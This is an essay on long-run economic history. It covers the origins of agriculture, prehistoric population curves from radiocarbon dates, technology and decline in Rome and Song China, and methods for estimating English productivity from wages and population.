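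Richerson and colleagues count about ten independent origins of farming, two of them (New Guinea and Amazonia) uncertain. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025) puts the number at a dozen. The origins are considered independent because each centre started with its own plants and had no farming neighbours at the time. For people on separate continents to invent farming within a few thousand years of each other, after 190,000 years without it, would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something had changed for all of them.

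### Why farming began when it did

Richerson and colleagues think climate was the common factor. Cores drilled from the Greenland ice and the sea floor show that the last Ice Age was dry and very unstable. Off California, the water temperature swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, compared with about 2°C since then. The air held roughly 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up to 250 by the time the Holocene (the present warm period) began, and plants grow less when carbon dioxide is scarcer.

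During the last ice age, weather that now ruins a harvest once a century might have done so once a decade. People who ate whatever had grown well that year could cope, but groups that relied on one or two plants could not. Even the fastest known shift to farming took some 4,000 years, and the climate kept changing before anyone could complete one. Richerson and colleagues argue that once the climate settled, farming became compulsory in the long run because an acre feeds more farmers than foragers. Neighbouring foragers had to take up farming, leave, or fight a larger group.

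The previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, is a problem for this account. Some records suggest that the climate then stayed stable for ten thousand years, yet nobody farmed. Richerson and colleagues answer mainly that people were not yet capable of farming, which fits poorly with the evidence against a sudden change in human abilities. It is more plausible that people had fewer skills to build on, since only about half of the 103 inventions on Colagè and d'Errico's list had appeared by 100,000 years ago.

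The rival explanation builds on the work of the economist Ester Boserup, who reversed Malthus's reasoning and argued that crowding drives people to find better ways of farming. In 1977 the archaeologist Mark Cohen applied her idea to the origin of farming. He argued that foragers slowly filled the world until shortages pushed them to grow food.

Richerson and colleagues object that people would have filled the world far too soon. They use the standard equation for a population that grows towards a limit:

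dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the density of people, K is the density that the land can support with existing techniques, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. The ratio N/K measures population pressure. If z₀ is the pressure at the start, the time needed to reach a pressure of z is

t = (1/r) × ln[z(1 − z₀) ÷ (z₀(1 − z))]

A population that starts at 1 per cent of its limit and can grow by 1 per cent a year reaches 99 per cent of the limit in 100 × ln(99 × 99), or about 920 years. Even 10,000 people spreading through an Old World able to feed 100 million foragers would get that close to the limit in about 1,400 years. Foragers with modern abilities had at least 30,000 years before farming began, so they should have been under population pressure for nearly all that time, and a constant pressure cannot explain why farming began so late.

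The calculation assumes a fixed limit on population. Richerson and colleagues concede that in the Ice Age, when the limit kept moving, populations may often have been far below or above it. If so, population pressure could have built up steadily only in the Holocene and still have mattered in some places. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* argues that it mattered in that region, using a population curve for the area around the seven sites with the region's earliest domesticated plants.

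*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* combines climate and population in one model. Children copy their elders' way of gathering each food, with occasional mistakes, and keep any version that works better. Each food has a best possible method, so improvement eventually stops. Nobody improves the methods for foods that nobody eats. A better climate raises the population until some of these neglected foods become worth gathering. People then get better at gathering them and keep the skill when the climate worsens. The paper calls the resulting series of plateaus, each with more people and better techniques than the last, "punctuated equilibria".

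For southwest Asia, however, the same paper argues that a sharp cold spell between about 13,000 and 11,600 years ago set off farming. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar swings during the Ice Age had not led to farming anywhere, and that villagers in the region became mobile again during the cold spell. They suspect that these people kept enough of their plant-processing skills to start farming quickly when the climate warmed.

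### Turning radiocarbon dates into population curves

Population pressure is hard to test with world totals, so archaeologists have turned to counts of radiocarbon dates. More people burn more wood and leave more bones, so there is more material to date. A laboratory measures how much radioactive carbon remains in a sample, which gives an age with a margin of error. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert that age into a spread of probabilities over calendar years. They add up the spreads for thousands of samples, giving each sample equal weight, and correct the total for the destruction of older material, as Surovell did using volcanic deposits. If the logarithm of the resulting curve rises in a straight line, the population grew exponentially, and the slope is its growth rate.

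The radiocarbon calibration curve has flat and steep stretches that create false peaks in the dates and blur real ones. One flat stretch covers the centuries around 11,600 years ago, when farming was starting. To account for this, researchers simulate thousands of samples of dates from a smoothly growing population and check whether the pattern of real dates departs from the simulated ones. Excavators also date some periods and sites more than others, so many researchers count several close dates from one site as a single occupation.

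No simulation corrects for a change in how much datable rubbish each person leaves. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* distrusts the population curves for this reason, since people who take up farming change how they live and what they make. If farmers leave twice as much datable material per person as foragers, and a region switches to farming over 500 years, the curve will show growth of 0.14 per cent a year even if the population has not grown.

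Cemeteries provide a partial check on the radiocarbon evidence. A growing population has more children for each adult, so its cemeteries contain a higher proportion of young skeletons. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compares this proportion with the radiocarbon curve. Both show faster growth after farming arrived, and the two are significantly correlated. This is better evidence that growth sped up than of how much it sped up.

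### Foragers and farmers at the same long-run rate

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foraging population there grew by 0.041 per cent a year, with a margin of 0.003. Without the correction for lost material, the rate is 0.053 per cent, so the correction does not create the result. Published curves for Europe, Australia and North America as a whole give similar rates. So do estimates of world population that do not use radiocarbon counts, at 0.043 per cent with a margin of 0.011. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not raise the long-run rate, and suggest that global climate or human biology set it.

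The European growth rate in this comparison averages foragers with farmers, because the dates run from 10,000 to 4,000 years ago but farmers reached central Europe only about 7,500 years ago and Britain about 6,000. Fitting a straight line can also hide a one-time jump in population. A single, permanent doubling of a region's population would have added only about 0.012 percentage points a year to its average growth rate over 6,000 years, which is about as much as the margin of error on the world estimate. The finding is evidence against a large, permanent rise in the growth rate, but the method could easily have missed a one-time jump in population.

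A rate of 0.04 per cent doubles a population in about 1,700 years and multiplies it about 55 times in 10,000:

1.0004^10,000 ≈ 55

Growth of about 0.04% a year would multiply a population by about 2 × 10¹⁷ over 100,000 years, which is impossible. Zahid and colleagues calculate backwards at this rate from a billion people in 1800 and get a few individuals 50,000 years ago, when there were certainly more. Earlier populations must have grown much more slowly or lost most of their gains.

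Forager populations probably went through both long periods of little growth and spells of rapid growth ended by crashes. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* reviews regional studies from Europe, Peru, Australia and Tasmania, and finds long static periods and swings that follow the climate, with growth centred on zero. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (2026) notes that living foraging populations typically grow by more than 1 per cent a year, and reports a proposal that our ancestors did the same between frequent crashes. At 1 per cent a year, a population grows 2.7-fold in a century. If a crash then killed about 62 per cent of it at the end of every century, long-run growth would be only 0.04 per cent a year.

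Small changes in births or deaths can greatly alter population growth. At 0.04 per cent a year, each generation of about 25 years is only 1 per cent larger than the last. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, at the death rates of modern foragers, women needed 4.11 births each to sustain this growth, and that 4.15 would have doubled the rate. Some cemetery research suggests that farming added two births per woman. With unchanged death rates, the population would have grown by about 1.6 per cent a year and been more than 3,000 times larger after 500 years. Deaths must therefore have risen nearly as much as births, and soon afterwards.

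These results shift the likely date of any jump in the growth rate. Wyoming's forager population was already growing a hundred times faster than Deevey's estimate for the time before farming. If that estimate is roughly right, the acceleration came with the end of the Ice Age and occurred among people who never farmed, too.

### Booms and collapses

Early farming populations did not grow steadily. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that between 7000 and 3000 BC, a region's population usually rose sharply after the first farmers arrived, fell within a few hundred years, and then went through further booms and busts around a rising trend. In ten of twelve regions in western Europe, the number of radiocarbon dates rose significantly when farming appeared and then returned to the trend, and in Scotland and Ireland it fell well below the trend. Some of the declines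 were roughly 30 to 60 per cent, comparable to the Black Death.

In Britain and Ireland, the number of radiocarbon dates rises by more than 1 per cent a year between about 4000 and 3850 BC, as cereals arrive. If the population grew at that rate for 150 years, it more than quadrupled, whereas at 0.04 per cent a year it would have grown by 6 per cent. Most regional booms in Europe were slower. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) finds growth rates mostly below 0.5 per cent a year, about half the growth rate of world population today.

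Pollen provides evidence of the collapses that does not depend on counting dates. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it had slightly earlier in southern Sweden and Denmark, which suggests that people had abandoned fields and pastures. The cause is uncertain. Tests of the twelve regions against seven climate records found almost no connection, leaving soil exhaustion, disease and reliance on too few crops as possible causes. *Multicentennial cycles*, however, finds that booms and busts across the continent as a whole correlated with solar activity and the stability of the climate.

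The size of the area studied also affects how clearly a population collapse shows up, because regions that boom and collapse at different times partly cancel out when researchers add them together. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds no steep fall after the early growth in central Europe and southern Scandinavia. Roe and Hinz (2024), in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, have begun to test how common such collapses were outside Europe.

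Farming also arrived abruptly in some places after long delays. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) describes a farming frontier south of Denmark that hardly moved for more than a thousand years from about 5200 BC. After 4000 BC, farmers spread rapidly as far as central Sweden. The paper models incoming farmers and resident foragers as two populations that compete for the same land. Each has its own growth rate and maximum size, contact raises deaths on both sides, and some foragers join the farmers. In most runs where farmers start with a tenth of the foragers' numbers, they outnumber the foragers within 400 years.

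### From regions to the world

Separate regional bursts like these need not add up to a global burst. Suppose ten regions, each with a million foragers, take up farming one after another, a thousand years apart. Each region's population rises to 10 million and then stops growing. The world total grows by 9 million every thousand years, from 10 million to 100 million, which is linear progress. Its growth rate falls from 0.064 per cent a year in the first millennium to 0.009 per cent in the last.

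World population did not slow down in this way, so farmers must have kept raising the limit after they first adopted farming. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* places one of the main population increases in central Europe and southern Scandinavia in the late fourth and early third millennia BC, thousands of years after the first central European farmers. The increase coincided with the wheel, the wagon and new ways of ploughing. Around Dongting Lake in southern China, *Study on the spatiotemporal distribution of Neolithic settlement clusters* (2026) counts about one new settlement every 15 years in the earliest farming phases and about one a year in the latest. Older villages are harder to find, which exaggerates the contrast, but villages also grew larger over this period.

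## Roman and Song Chinese invention

The evidence for the booms and collapses of early farming regions is mostly counts of archaeological dates, skeletons and villages. The Roman Empire and China under the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) also left machines, tax accounts and technical books, so historians can follow particular techniques. Both societies invented, borrowed and built on a large scale for a few centuries. Some of their most productive industries then shrank. Historians still argue over how inventive the two societies were and why neither industrialised.

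### Finley's case against the ancients

In 1965 the historian Moses Finley argued, in *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World*, that the Greeks and Romans had invented little and used even less of it. Finley's list of their inventions, which includes the gear, the screw, the water mill, glass-blowing and concrete, seemed short for fifteen centuries. The water mill was the main example of an invention they neglected, because written sources rarely mention it until late in the Empire.

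Older scholars attributed the limited technical progress of antiquity to ancient ways of thinking. *The Cambridge Economic History of the Greco-Roman World* lists their reasons, which include a religious reverence for nature, an education based on rhetoric, and ancient scholars' disdain for practical work. Finley instead looked to what people wanted, arguing in *The Ancient Economy* (1973) that growth and efficiency have not been important goals for most of history. A Roman landowner wanted a safe income and social standing, which a better machine did not provide.

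The Roman biographer Suetonius writes that an engineer offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns. Vespasian rewarded the man but declined the device, saying that he had to feed the common people. Vespasian was providing work on a public building site, so his decision is poor evidence of how a miller or mine operator, who paid for labour out of profits, would have treated such a device.

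Mokyr argues in *Classical Antiquity* that the harsh verdict on the ancients is overdone, partly because so little evidence survives and partly because critics judge them by a goal they did not have. The second reason concedes Finley's point about motives. Whether the Romans used their machines is a separate question, which archaeologists can answer by looking for the machines.

### Counting water mills

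The Roman architect Vitruvius described a water mill in about 25 BC. A stream turned a vertical wooden wheel, and gears carried the motion through a right angle to drive the millstones. Smith points out in *The Pre-Industrial Source of Power* that people were still grinding corn with essentially the same machine 2,000 years later.

Historians who rely on documents date the spread of the water mill late. Munro (2002), in *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth Centuries*, puts widespread use no earlier than the fourth or fifth century AD. The archaeologist Andrew Wilson, in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*, explains that mentions of mills rise suddenly because the kind of text that survives changes. Most surviving Greek and Roman literature is poetry, drama, history or philosophy, and its writers had little reason to mention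 a mill. From the fourth century onwards, law codes, saints' lives and monastery charters survive, and these mention mills often.

Remains of water mills are most numerous from the second and third centuries AD, a period when no surviving literary source mentions them. Örjan Wikander made this argument in 1984, and over the next 22 years the number of known sites tripled and the peak became sharper. Wilson considers whether the peak could be an accident of survival. Rivers destroy old mills, but they have had longer to destroy Roman ones than medieval ones. Stone buildings last better than wooden ones, but many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden too, and archaeologists can identify a site from its millstones whatever its walls were made of. Excavators may still have searched harder for Roman remains than for early medieval ones.

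*Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world*, the archaeologist Kevin Greene's 2000 reconsideration of Finley, drew on finds like these to argue that the Romans applied their inventions widely. The most impressive site is Barbegal, near Arles in southern France, where an aqueduct fed sixteen wheels in two rows down a hillside in the second century AD. Lime deposits on the woodwork suggest that the wheels stood idle for several months each year, so the mills may have made ship's biscuit for the sailing season instead of daily bread for the town. Barbegal proves that Roman engineers could build on this scale, but only the wider count of mills shows that the technique was common.

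Mining used water power on a still larger scale. At gold mines in Spain, Roman engineers stored water in tanks above the workings and released it to wash away whole hillsides. Wilson (2002), in *Machines, power and the ancient economy*, concludes that the Romans used water power widely and in several forms by the first century AD. At Três Minas, a gold mine in Portugal, about a thousand stone mortars of nearly identical proportions suggest that machines crushed the ore, though nobody has shown that water drove them. The large-scale washing of hillsides stopped in the third century, and Wilson thinks this may have hurt the economy by cutting the supply of gold and other metals.

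### Lead, shipwrecks and a lost skill

Smelting lead and silver ore puts lead into the air. Some of it drifts to Greenland, where snow buries it in yearly layers. McConnell and colleagues (2018) took several lead measurements from each year's layer in an ice core and used a wind model to estimate European emissions from 1100 BC to AD 800. Emissions rose with Phoenician expansion, rose faster as Carthage and then Rome mined Spain, and peaked under the early Empire. They fell sharply when the Antonine plague struck in the 160s AD, fell again with a plague in the third century, and then stayed low for more than 500 years.

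The lead pollution in the ice is dated far better than anything from the earlier periods, but it tracks the scale of one industry. Emissions depend on how many mines were working, on the ore and on the smelting method. A mine owner could raise the lead in the ice as much by opening ten more pits with old tools as by using better tools. The record is therefore good evidence that Roman activity expanded for centuries and then contracted, but weak evidence about invention.

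Shipwreck evidence has a similar limitation. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue lists over a thousand ancient wrecks, and the largest numbers date from the last two centuries BC and the first two AD. Divers find ancient wrecks mainly by the mounds of pottery jars the ships carried. Merchants later moved much of their wine into wooden barrels, which rot, so part of the later fall in known wrecks is due to the change in containers. Divers have also explored the coasts of France and Italy much more thoroughly than those of North Africa.

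The best evidence of a lost skill is a corroded lump of bronze that divers recovered in 1901 from a ship that sank off the Greek island of Antikythera in the first century BC. It contained at least thirty interlocking gears. By turning a handle, its owner could follow the positions of the Sun and Moon and predict eclipses. The next surviving devices of comparable complexity are the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe.

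The craft of making geared devices like the one from Antikythera probably did not vanish in one step, since a much simpler geared calendar survives from the Byzantine Empire of about the sixth century. In the simulation by Kolodny and colleagues, a tool is more likely to disappear when few people know it. At most a few workshops can have made devices like the Antikythera one, and a few deaths without apprentices are enough to end such a craft. Thousands of people knew how to build a water mill, and people kept building them through the collapse of the western Empire. Wilson's count of mills rises slightly in the seventh century, mainly because of wooden tidal mills in Ireland, which Rome never ruled.

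### Why Roman expansion ended

Slavery may have discouraged some inventions, but it cannot explain a reversal in the third century. The old argument is that owners of cheap slaves had no reason to save labour. If that were the main cause, machines should have spread most slowly where and when slaves were most numerous. Slaves were probably most numerous in Italy in the first centuries BC and AD, the same period in which water power came into wide use. Slaves also had to be bought and fed, so a mill that replaced several of them saved money.

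Weak demand explains the timing better. Most Romans were poor and bought little beyond food and clothing. The large customers were the army, the mints and the cities, and only their demand was large enough to make an aqueduct with sixteen mills, or a mine that washed a mountain of gravel, profitable. Plague and civil war then shrank all three. The silver content of the coinage fell along with the lead levels in the ice, which fits a shortage of newly mined metal. On this account, the Romans kept most of their technical knowledge, but fewer of them could use it profitably.

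Neither explanation accounts for why Rome did not industrialise while it was still prosperous. The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* summarises the historian Bret Devereaux's argument that Britain industrialised by using steam engines to pump water out of coal mines and then applying steam to a textile industry that was ready for it, and that Rome had neither the mines nor the industry. Mokyr counts imperial Rome among the economies that grew rich mainly through commerce. The Romans also lacked cast iron, printing and the compass, all of which China had by the eleventh century.

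### What was new in Song China

The Song emperors reunited most of China after decades of division. Chinese printers had been carving whole pages into wooden blocks since the Tang dynasty (618 to 907), and in the 1040s a craftsman named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. A military manual of 1044 contains recipes for gunpowder. The scholar Shen Kuo described a magnetised needle in about 1088, and an early twelfth-century text describes sailors steering by one. In 1012 the emperor distributed seed of a fast-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam.

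Part of the Song burst was wider use of older knowledge. Wagner, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, dates the blast furnace, which melts iron so that it can be cast, to the third century BC in China and the twelfth century AD in Europe. The new element in Song ironmaking was mineral fuel.

The rice also did less than textbooks once claimed. In the usual account, abundant cheap food allowed the population to multiply and people to move into industry and trade. Deng (2013), in *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127*, objects that cheap food did little for industry under later dynasties and that low prices discourage farmers from growing a surplus. The yield figures also cast doubt on the usual account. According to Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, average yields of husked rice rose from 195 to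 230 jin per mu (a jin is about half a kilogram and a mu a fifteenth of a hectare) during the Northern Song (960 to 1127, before the dynasty lost the north). That is an increase of 18 per cent, while the population more than tripled over roughly the same period.

Deng explains the growth by external pressures. The climate cooled after 1000, the rice-growing belt moved south, and floods and droughts ruined northern fields. People took up work outside farming, and the extra income supported larger families. Deng checks the population figures against salt sales, because people eat much the same amount of salt whatever its price. Salt sales grew by about 1 per cent a year between 995 and 1078, close to the growth in registered households.

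### How much iron?

The iron industry is the main support for the idea that Song China came close to an industrial revolution, and the claim rests on one year's tax receipts. In 1962 the historian Robert Hartwell published an estimate for about 1078 in *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries*. Two lists of iron receipts survive, and they disagree region by region. Hartwell concluded that one list covered works under official regulation and the other covered private works, and that each recorded a tax of a tenth. Multiplying both by ten gave the following:

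35,638 + 36,787 + 2,166 = 74,591 tons

The last number includes estimates for ironworks that the list names without giving tax receipts. Smelters attached to mints, shipyards and army units paid no tax, and smugglers avoided it, so Hartwell suggested that untaxed output might have equaled taxed output. A later estimate of 125,000 tons became the standard figure, and Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* still gives it, along with a sixfold rise in output since 800.

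Hartwell's estimate of 75,000 tons depends almost entirely on multiplying the receipts by ten. Figures from Xuzhou support this multiplier, since the receipts for 1078 record 206 tons, about 9 per cent of the 2,340 tons that officials expected from the works there in 1084. But Deng describes a rule under which the state took a fifth, and a multiplier of five would reduce the estimate to about 38,000 tons. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, calls Hartwell's method seriously flawed and the calculation unreliable, but finds the total quite credible. Wagner later judged the total to be of the right order of magnitude.

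Broadberry and colleagues prefer the estimate of the historian Liu, who put peak iron output, in 1078, at around 13,500 tons by adding up the iron that the government used for coins and bought for other purposes. That would be about 140 grams a year for each person in the empire, against 1.2 kilograms on Hartwell's figure. Liu counts what the state consumed, which probably leaves out many of the ploughs, pots and nails that farmers bought, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. Output in the best-known burst of pre-industrial industry could therefore have peaked almost anywhere between 13,500 tons and ten times that.

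### Smelting with coal

The evidence that ironmasters burned coal or coke is much firmer. Wagner cites a poem in which the official Su Shi describes a coal-fired furnace near Xuzhou, with its stinking blast and molten metal, after the discovery of coal there in the winter of 1078–79. Many Song iron objects contain a lot of sulphur, which comes from coal. The clearest proof is radiocarbon dating. Coal is so old that its radioactive carbon has all decayed, so iron smelted with it appears much older than it is. Three cast-iron objects from the Song and the following Yuan dynasty gave ages of between 11,540 and 13,840 years. Qiu Shihua and Cai Lianzhen calculated that such iron was made with about seven parts coal to three parts charcoal. The carbon from the coal might have entered the iron when a foundry remelted it, but Wagner thinks the large blast furnaces used coal, because they needed far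 more fuel.

Coal saved the forests of the north but added sulphur to the iron. As little as 0.1 per cent sulphur makes wrought iron, the tough iron that smiths hammer into shape, almost useless. Limestone in the furnace removes sulphur only at very high temperatures, which need a very strong blast of air. Wagner guesses that the light water wheels of Song China could not supply such a blast. All 39 Song iron coins in one set of analyses contained at least 0.15 per cent sulphur. Iron made with coal was therefore probably good for pots, coins and salt pans, while smiths still depended on charcoal.

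Abraham Darby met the same obstacle in England after 1709, when he began smelting with coke at Coalbrookdale. He made cast-iron pots, and his works supplied iron for forging only after it installed a steam engine to strengthen its water power and so raise the furnace temperature. Song ironmasters had smelted with coke six centuries earlier, but they had no steam engine to help them reach higher temperatures.

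The Chinese did not lose their knowledge of ironmaking after the Song. Traditional works were still making coke by several old methods in the early twentieth century, so Wagner finds no reason to believe the historian Mark Elvin's suggestion that the Chinese forgot how to make it. In *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate*, Wagner judges that China had the world's largest and most efficient iron industry until about 1700. But output may have fallen after the Song. Broadberry and colleagues cite the Ming official Qiu Jun, who estimated that metal production in the Ming dynasty (1368 to 1644) was one or two tenths of its previous level.

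### Income per person

*China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021) estimates Chinese output for each decade from 980 to 1840. The table gives some of its figures, with 1840 set at 100.

| Year | Dynasty | Population | Total output | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | Northern Song | 9 | 13 | 138 |
| 1020 | Northern Song | 12 | 20 | 170 |
| 1080 | Northern Song | 23 | 33 | 145 |
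| 1120 | Northern Song | 30 | 37 | 122 |
| 1400 | Ming | 17 | 22 | 128 |
| 1500 | Ming | 28 | 37 | 132 |
| 1600 | Ming | 39 | 51 | 132 |
| 1700 | Qing | 34 | 58 | 172 |
| 1750 | Qing | 63 | 77 | 121 |
| 1840 | Qing | 100 | 100 | 100 |

China's total output rose unevenly. It nearly tripled between 980 and 1120, growing about 0.8 per cent a year, though part of that was recovery from the wars before reunification. In 1400 output was 40 per cent below its 1120 level, even though the Ming ruled more territory, and it did not pass that level until about 1500.

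Income per person in Song China peaked around 1020 and then fell for a century, during which movable type, the gunpowder recipes and the iron boom all came. Malthus's reasoning would predict this, since better techniques ended up feeding more people. Falling income is therefore not by itself a sign that invention was failing.

The series is less reliable than its one-decimal figures suggest. It has no estimates between 1120 and 1400, a gap that covers the whole of the Southern Song (1127 to 1279) and the Mongol conquest. Agriculture makes up two thirds of output in the base year, and Broadberry and colleagues estimate it as cultivated land times average yield. They assume that textile output grew in line with population and food processing in line with the harvest, so the figures would not show the effect of a new loom that doubled each weaver's output.

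Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, found another mistake. The original estimates implied that the government produced over 35 per cent of Chinese output in the early Ming, when European states in peacetime rarely spent 10 per cent. Broadberry and colleagues accepted the point and cut their Ming incomes by an average of 13.8 per cent, which made the fall from the Song peak larger. Solar also doubts the second peak, around 1700, because war and famine had recently killed about a fifth of the population and historians describe the years from 1660 to 1690 as a depression. If the peak is real, it may resemble the high wages after the Black Death, when survivors had more land each.

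The share of land in income allows a rough check on technology over the whole period. Cultivated land per person fell from about 9 mu at its Northern Song peak to about 3 mu by the late Qing. Suppose again that labour receives two thirds of output and land one third. Income per person is then

y = A × (land per person)^⅓

where A is total factor productivity. Cutting land per person to a third should reduce income to 0.69 of its former level. Between 1020 and 1840 it actually fell to 0.59, so A must have fallen by about 15 per cent. If land's share was a half, A hardly changed. Given the errors in the data, the safest reading is that farming productivity in this sense made no measurable progress in eight centuries. The population grew more than eightfold over the same years, by settling nearly three times as much farmland and working each field much harder. A historian who used population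 alone to measure technology would see steady advance where this calculation finds none.

### Efflorescences

In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) calls such periods efflorescences, meaning sustained spurts in which population, living standards, cities and techniques all advance together. Goldstone uses the term to argue that pre-industrial economies did more than stagnate between crises, with examples including medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China. According to the economist Jón Steinsson, such episodes typically lasted a few hundred years in one region and then petered out, and living standards fell back to where they had been.

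By the strict definition, Northern Song China had an efflorescence of only about forty years, from 980 to 1020, according to estimates by Broadberry and colleagues. After that, population rose but income fell. Qing China does not meet the definition after 1700, because population tripled while income per person dropped by more than 40 per cent. Goldstone wrote before these estimates existed, and the estimates would miss gains in weaving or trade. Still, "efflorescence" describes total output and technique in these cases better than living standards.

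It also leaves open how an efflorescence differs from the start of modern growth. Goldstone (2015) argues in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* that modern growth means continuing innovation in many areas, from energy and transport to the organisation of production and government, and that more iron or cotton would not be enough. In an exchange with the sociologist Joseph Bryant, Goldstone also rejected the assumption that such a large change must have needed long preparation, which he called a "linear" style of thinking. If Goldstone is right, a region's earlier bursts need not have brought it any closer to an industrial revolution.

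### Why China did not industrialise first

The economic historian Eric Jones called Song China the first credible candidate for an industrial revolution. In 1973, Mark Elvin proposed that a "high-level equilibrium trap" had prevented one. He argued that Chinese farmers became so good at their traditional methods that they could improve little further without modern inputs such as chemical fertiliser, and that population growth consumed the surplus above subsistence. Labour became cheap while land, wood and metal became expensive, so people gained little by building machines that saved labour but used up materials.

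The Qing figures fit this account well. Average grain yields reached 326 jin per mu by 1850, against 210 to 230 under the Song, while land per person shrank. But most of the fall in land per person came under the Qing, some five centuries after the Northern Song boom. The population also fell by more than 40 per cent between 1120 and 1400, which should have released China from the trap, yet no comparable burst of invention followed. The trap may help to explain why eighteenth-century China was poor, but it doesn't explain why the Song burst ended.

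The economist Justin Yifu Lin made a similar objection in 1995 and proposed a different cause. Before modern science, improvements came from experience, when a farmer or smith happened on something that worked. A country with more farmers and smiths made more of these chance discoveries, which favoured China. But such discoveries become rarer as people use up the easy improvements. From the seventeenth century, Europeans increasingly found new techniques by planned experiment, which does not depend on population size in the same way. Lin thinks China missed this change because its ablest men spent their youth memorising the Confucian classics for the civil service examinations.

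Lin's account fits the fact that invention slowed while the population multiplied, and Mokyr similarly blames the limited scientific knowledge behind most early techniques. The examinations are the weaker part of Lin's account, because they already dominated the careers of educated men under the Song, when invention flourished. They might explain why China had no scientific revolution, but not why the eleventh century was more inventive than the fifteenth.

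Conquest and government policy fit the timing of the decline better. In 1078, two neighbouring northern prefectures, Cizhou and Xingzhou, supplied more than 75 per cent of the iron delivered to the state under quota. The Song court lost both when the Jurchen, a people from the north-east, conquered northern China in 1126–27. The Mongols later conquered the whole country. The early Ming emperors then fixed people's occupations and places of residence by registration and moved about a sixth of the population to devastated land. Broadberry and colleagues attribute the slump in Ming metals largely to state cuts in coinage and weapons, and report that private producers made up the loss only under the Qing, once the government stopped prohibiting them. However, metals and mining together, including the much larger salt industry, made up only 1.9 per cent of output in the base year, so policy can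 explain the end of the iron boom without explaining the path of the whole economy.

Another group of historians, the California School, held that the richest parts of China kept pace with the richest parts of Europe until about 1800, when Britain pulled ahead thanks to convenient coal and colonial land. Broadberry and Guan (2023), in *Regional Variation of GDP per Head within China, 1080-1850*, find that income per person in the Yangzi Delta, China's richest area, was 64 to 67 per cent above the national average. Even so, they date the Delta's decisive fall behind Europe's leaders to about 1700, before steam power or cotton mills, so coal and colonies may have widened a gap that already existed. Solar argues that if the peak of 1700 is false, the gap may have opened as early as the fifteenth or sixteenth century.

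### Techniques that outlived their regions

After the Jurchen conquered northern China, ironmaking moved with them. Wagner describes a twelfth-century centre in their homeland, in what is now Heilongjiang, with housing for perhaps a thousand workers and more than fifty smelting sites around one mine. The blast furnace reached Europe in the same century, possibly from China by way of Iran. Mokyr notes that medieval Europeans also adopted paper, Arabic numerals and navigational instruments from other societies. A technique could therefore keep spreading and improving elsewhere even if it stagnated where it began.

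Rome and Song China are strong evidence that technology does not rise smoothly within a region. In both, output grew for generations, then fell by amounts too large to be noise, and took centuries to recover. They are weak evidence about the world as a whole, because a craft disappears from the world only when every place that practises it loses it. Kremer's table of world population shows two pauses, with 190 million people in both AD 200 and AD 500 and 360 million in both 1200 and 1300. Plague and conquest killed enough people in those centuries to produce these pauses even if the world's stock of techniques was still growing.

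## England from 1250 to 1870

England has the best long record for working out when productivity began to rise. For almost every decade from the 1250s to the 1860s, historians can estimate how much a labourer's daily wage would buy and roughly how many people lived in the country. The population figures before 1540 come from village and manor records, and the later ones from parish registers of baptisms, marriages and burials. The record also covers the start of the Industrial Revolution, so historians can apply the same method to the centuries before and after it.

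### Why wages mislead

The Black Death reached England in 1348, and further plagues kept the population falling until about 1450, when it was half its 1300 level. The survivors could leave the poorest soils, and landlords had to compete for workers. Wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which suggests that the smaller population, rather than a burst of invention, had raised wages.

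In the eighteenth century, by contrast, wages understate technological progress. The real wages of building labourers fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although the first cotton machinery and James Watt's steam engine appeared in those years. Economic historians call the stagnation of wages in early industrial England "Engels' Pause", after Friedrich Engels, who thought that factory owners were taking the gains. But the population was growing fast, which by Malthus's reasoning would hold wages down.

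### Estimating productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, developed a method for separating these effects. It starts from the labour demand curve, which gives the wage that employers will pay for each size of workforce. In its simplest form the curve is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α

W is the real wage, A is total factor productivity, Z is the amount of land, which does not change, and L is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how strongly the shortage of land pulls wages down as the workforce grows. In logarithms, written in small letters, the curve becomes a straight line:

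w = constant + a − αl

A plague reduces l, the number of workers, and moves the economy along this line to higher wages. Better techniques raise a and shift the whole line upwards, so employers pay more for the same number of workers. Wages, population and the slope α together determine a for each decade.

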